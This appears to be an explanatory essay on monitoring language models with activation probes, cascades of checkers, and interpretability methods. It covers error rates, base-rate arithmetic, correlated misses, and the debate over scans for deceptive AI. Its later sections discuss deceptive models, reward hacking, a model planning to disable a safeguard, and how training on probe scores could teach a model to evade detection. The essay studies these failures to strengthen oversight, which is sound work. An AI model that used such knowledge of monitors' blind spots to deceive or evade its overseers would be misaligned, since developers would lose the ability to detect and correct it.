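Here vⱼ is the score of token j, and αⱼ is a learned weight for its relevance. For example, if the stretch were three tokens long instead of ten, scores of −2, 4 and 3 with weights of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3 would give −0.2 + 2.4 + 0.9 = 3.1. Adding harmless text around the three tokens does not change this result, and a single stray high score counts for less than several in a row. The real probe combines ten such calculations, each with its own weights. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* introduced the version without weights earlier.

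Training on long prompts worked as well, but it made training 22 times as expensive.

The new probe largely solved the problem of length, but other changes in the traffic still hurt its performance. The next table compares it with Gemini 2.5 Flash, which read the prompts as text and judged them directly.

| Kind of prompt | Measure | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday request | Wrongly flagged | 0.7% | 0.3% |
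| Harmless question about security | Wrongly flagged | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Short attack | Missed | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Long attack | Missed | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Attack that builds up over several turns | Missed | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Attack that another model had disguised | Missed | 42.5% | 20.7% |

Overall, the probe did slightly worse than Gemini 2.5 Flash, with a weighted error of 2.6% against 2.0%, but at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. To reflect what a company can tolerate, the weighting counts flagging an everyday request ten times as much as missing an attack, because almost all requests are everyday ones.

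Alfano and colleagues studied sessions in which an agent uses tools over many steps. Half of their test sessions ran past 19,000 tokens, and the longest reached 221,000. Their probe keeps a running memory of 128 numbers that it updates at every token, so each score reflects the earlier conversation as well as the current word. Both the probe and language models that read the text still got worse at detection as the earlier conversation grew longer. The probe did better than the language models at every length, but the comparison is uncertain beyond 128,000 tokens of earlier text because only 29 sessions were that long.

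At the looser setting, the probe's first alert came before or during the first harmful passage in 66% of the 2,828 harmful sessions and after it in 28%. The other 6% had no alert. A late alert can end a session, but by then the agent may already have acted.

### A hundred bad conversations in a million

Suppose a service handles a million conversations, 100 of them bad, and its monitor has a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 1%. The monitor flags 90 of the bad conversations and 9,999 of the other 999,900, so fewer than one flag in a hundred is correct.

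A second check of the same quality can look only at the flagged conversations. If its errors are independent of the first check's errors, it keeps 90% of the 90 and 1% of the 9,999:

| Checks that must agree | Bad conversations flagged | False alarms | Correct share of flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 90 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| Two, with independent errors | 81 | 100 | 45% |
| Two, with identical errors | 90 | 9,999 | 0.9% |

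The extra check costs nine true detections and removes 99% of the false alarms. If both checks make the same mistakes, it removes none.

Published test results can look much better than this because harmful cases are common in test data. Alfano and colleagues report that, over whole conversations, their stricter setting catches 80.2% of harmful ones and wrongly flags 0.98% of harmless ones, while their looser setting catches 94.1% and wrongly flags 5.44%. In their test set, 45% of the conversations were harmful, so 93% of the flags at the looser setting were correct. In the example with a million conversations, the same setting would produce 94 correct flags and about 54,400 false ones.

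The false positive rate depends on who is using the model. The looser setting flagged 0.56% of 3,217 harmless coding sessions from another source, but 6.93% of harmless sessions from the real-deployment part of the test set. A company therefore can't estimate its own false positives by multiplying its traffic by a rate from someone else's test.

### Sending doubtful cases to a stronger checker

A cascade is a practical form of the second check. The probe scores everything, and a slower, more accurate model reads only the conversations whose probe scores are inconclusive. In Google's version, the system passes prompts that score below a lower threshold, flags those above an upper threshold, and sends the rest to a Gemini model. Kramár and colleagues found that a cascade that sent about 8% of prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash made fewer weighted errors than the probe or Flash alone. A cheaper setting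 still beat Flash at about a fiftieth of its cost. The uncertainty ranges for most of these settings overlap, so the saving is much better established than the gain in accuracy.

Anthropic's probe never refuses anything on its own. When its score crosses a threshold, the system calls a checker built from Claude Haiku 4.5 and combines the two scores:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × checker score

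Suppose the decision threshold is 0, the probe scores a conversation at 2 and the checker scores it at −3. The final score is 1.1 − 1.35 = −0.25, so the conversation continues.

Cunningham and colleagues ran this system on a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, without letting it block anything. The probe escalated about 5.5% of the traffic, and the full system would have refused 0.05%. At those rates, out of a million conversations, the probe would send 55,000 to the checker and the system would refuse 500. If 100 of the million were bad, at least 400 of the refusals would be mistakes, though they would affect only about one in 2,500 harmless conversations. The system cost about a fortieth as much to run as an earlier one in which a large checker read everything. The probe accounts for only part of that saving, because an updated checker and faster software had already cut the earlier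 system's cost by a factor of three.

Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours attacking the system and found one serious weakness in about 198,000 attempts, the lowest rate of the four designs that Anthropic compared. This is good evidence that the whole system resists determined attackers, but it doesn't measure the recall of the probe alone.

No later stage can catch a conversation that the probe misses, so the probe's threshold should be low. Suppose the probe catches 99 of the 100 bad conversations and escalates 5.5% of the harmless ones. A checker with 90% recall and a 1% false positive rate then leaves 89 correct flags and 550 false ones. Compared with using a probe as strict as the checker, this catches eight more bad conversations but raises 450 more false alarms.

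All of this arithmetic treats the two stages' errors as independent, and Google's own figures suggest that they are not. Both the probe and Gemini 2.5 Flash go wrong much more often on harmless questions about security than on everyday requests. Suppose that 1% of harmless traffic concerns security. The probe then wrongly flags 0.76% of all harmless traffic and Flash 0.44%. If their errors had nothing to do with each other, both would flag the same harmless conversation 33 times in a million. But if their errors are independent only within each kind of traffic, the number is

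1,000,000 × (0.99 × 0.007 × 0.003 + 0.01 × 0.067 × 0.141) ≈ 115

or three and a half times as many. Most of these false alarms fall on people who ask about security for good reasons.

A probe and a separate checker still make a better pair than two checkers. Cunningham and colleagues compared how different detectors ranked about 7,000 attempts to obtain information about weapons. The small checker's ranking agreed less with the probe's than with another checker's. Averaging the small checker's scores with the probe's also stopped more attacks than averaging them with the other checker's. The probe seems to pick up something that checkers miss when they read the text.

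The probe and the checkers can still share faults in their training data. Anthropic trained the probe on the same exchanges as the checkers, with labels from another of its classifiers. Alfano and colleagues also took their labels from a language model. When they examined passages that their probe had flagged but the model had labelled harmless, many appeared to contain harm that the model had missed. The probe was right in those cases and the labels were wrong, but any detector trained on such labels would tend to miss a kind of harm that they consistently omit.

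### Ten concepts, each read one time in five

Independence also matters for methods that read only a fraction of a model's concepts. Their defenders can argue that partial coverage is enough, because an overseer doesn't need to read a whole plan. A plan to disable a safeguard might involve the safeguard, secrecy, timing, the people who could notice and half a dozen other things, and any one of them could start an investigation. If a plan needs ten concepts and a method reads each with probability 0.2, the chance of reading at least one is

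1 − 0.8¹⁰ = 0.89

provided that the misses are independent. If the method reads either all ten or none, the chance is only 0.2. Between these extremes, the result depends on how many separate chances the ten concepts really provide:

| How the misses occur | Chance of reading at least one concept |
|---|---|
| Independently | 89% |
| In five pairs | 67% |
| In two groups of five | 36% |
| All together | 20% |

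Some misses seem partly due to chance. A rare concept missing from one sparse autoencoder's dictionary may appear in another's, so combining several dictionaries would make the misses more independent.

Most of the other evidence suggests that readings tend to miss the same things. Dictionaries tend to lack rare concepts, so they could miss almost all of a plan made of unusual ideas. Larger dictionaries mostly fail on the same tokens as smaller ones. The choice of layer can also hide a whole subject, as happened when NLAs read the model with the planted objective at too late a layer.

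Methods can also miss the same concepts because they use the same vocabulary. The logit lens, the tuned lens and the J-lens all score the same list of tokens. All three can miss a concept that no token expresses, at every layer, so running them together gives much less than three independent chances of detecting it. NLAs can describe an idea that takes a whole phrase, but as Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe them, they also pass everything through language. Probes and sparse autoencoder features don't depend on the model's vocabulary, so adding one of those to a lens probably helps more than adding another lens.

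A plan may be easier to read than most of what a model does, since it probably requires the flexible reasoning that suits the J-lens. But nobody has measured how often a method that misses one part of a real plan also misses the others. The 89% should therefore be treated as an upper limit, and the true figure for a single method may be much closer to 20%.

False alarms also accumulate over ten concepts. If each concept's detector has a false positive rate of 1% and the errors are independent, at least one of the ten fires on 9.6% of harmless conversations. Requiring at least two detectors to fire cuts this to 0.43%, but it also cuts the chance of detecting the plan from 89% to 62%, even if misses are independent. Many parts of a dangerous plan are also ordinary on their own, so an overseer wouldn't learn much from a correct reading of "schedule" or "password".

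### What a flag supports and what silence supports

In the example with a million conversations, a flag raises the chance that a conversation is bad from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 112, which justifies a closer look but not a ban. Having no flag lowers the chance to about 1 in 99,000, which is reassuring about that conversation, but ten bad conversations in the million still go unflagged.

Both conclusions rely on a measured recall. For misuse, developers can estimate it from labelled attacks. For a model that deceives its developers on its own initiative, nobody has a collection of real cases to test on. Suppose an overseer thinks there is a 10% chance that a model is deceptive, and a probe wrongly flags 1% of honest models. This is what a reading would imply for different values of the unknown recall:

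| Probe's recall | Chance of deception after a flag | Chance of deception after silence |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 53% | 9.2% |
| 50% | 85% | 5.3% |
| 90% | 91% | 1.1% |

A flag is strong evidence in every row because its strength depends heavily on the false positive rate, which researchers can estimate on models they believe to be honest. The absence of a flag could give almost any amount of reassurance, from none to a great deal. A tool with poor recall can therefore be worth using for its flags, even though the absence of one gives very little reassurance.

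Running a probe on more conversations doesn't necessarily make it more likely to catch a deceptive model. If the probe had an independent 20% chance of catching the model in each conversation, the chance of missing it in all of ten conversations would be only 11%. But if the probe can't detect that kind of deception at all, it will miss the model no matter how many conversations it checks.

The trust a flag deserves also depends on what produced it. A probe's error rate has been measured in tests, while an NLA's description is a hypothesis until someone checks it another way. There is rarely time to do that during live monitoring, so it usually makes sense to respond to a single flag by sending the conversation to another check.

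### Hopes for a reliable scan

Amodei hopes interpretability will provide much more than one layer in a cascade. He describes a "brain scan" that would very likely find a wide range of faults in a model, including tendencies to deceive or seek power. Developers would scan a model, train it further to fix any problems, and scan it again. In 2025, he bet strongly that the field would develop such a scan within five to ten years, and he gave Anthropic the goal of reliably detecting most model problems by 2027.

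He argues partly that the alternative, judging a model by its behaviour, is unreliable because a deceptive model tries to look honest. He compares it to finding terrorists by asking people whether they are terrorists. He also worries that very capable systems will arrive before the scan does.

Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, made the opposing case the same year in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*. He argued that the methods make errors, that researchers have no ground truth to check them against, and that proving a model contains no deception is very hard. He thought behavioural tests also have serious limits, and doubted that either approach would become highly reliable on its current path. He still wanted interpretability as one layer of defence among several, since it can catch some problems that the others miss.

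Amodei and Nanda differ mainly on what a clean result could show. With Amodei's scan, it would mean that a model is probably free of serious faults. Nanda's layer only has to catch some cases that nothing else would. The evidence so far favours Nanda. Probes add information to text-based checkers, and NLAs have helped explain real faults, but no test has measured what share of a real model's problems any of these tools would find. Nanda's argument does not rule out a reliable scan, and Amodei's five to ten years have barely begun, though the 2027 goal looks much harder to meet.

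Recent practice also looks more like layered monitoring than a single scan. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes how the company monitors internal use of its models. Activation probes are "layer 0", followed by a model that reviews the activity, an agent that investigates, a further automated investigation, and finally people.

A chain of monitors can miss things for reasons unrelated to activations. For example, a probe with 99% recall catches nothing on a system where nobody installed it. In *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring*, monika_j and Hobbhahn (2026) want independent evaluators to work inside AI companies and test claims about their monitors. These include claims that the monitors run everywhere the company uses its models internally, that they would detect a model that went rogue there, and that the monitors themselves can be trusted.

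### Training a model to pass its own scan

Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) reports a clear internal signal when models cheat to earn a high score, and describes probes that detect it in real time. A developer could use such a probe to monitor training. The developer could also reward the model for low probe scores, but many researchers warn against this.

Suppose a developer has ten versions of a model, five honest and five deceptive, and a probe that flags four of the deceptive ones and none of the honest ones. Discarding the flagged versions reduces the share of deceptive models from half to a sixth. But the remaining deceptive model is one the probe can't detect, so scanning the six again reveals nothing.

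Training on the probe's score makes the same kind of selection through a great many small adjustments. It can lower the score by making the model more honest or by changing how the model represents deception, and the reward is the same either way. Afterwards, the developer can't tell from a low score on that probe which of these happened.

Alfano and colleagues cite evidence that monitoring a model's written reasoning becomes less reliable when training optimises against the monitor. They are still interested in whether probe scores could provide a useful training signal. They list as an open question how well probes would work against models that deliberately try to evade them, particularly if developers have optimised on the scores. OpenAI's account of its monitoring has a section on avoiding incentives for evasion.

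A developer who wants to train on readings should keep at least one detector out of training, ideally one that works differently. The developer can then test the model with a check it was never rewarded for passing. Two probes built from the same labels at the same layer would probably be too similar for this, because a change in the model that stops one from detecting the concept is likely to weaken the other.
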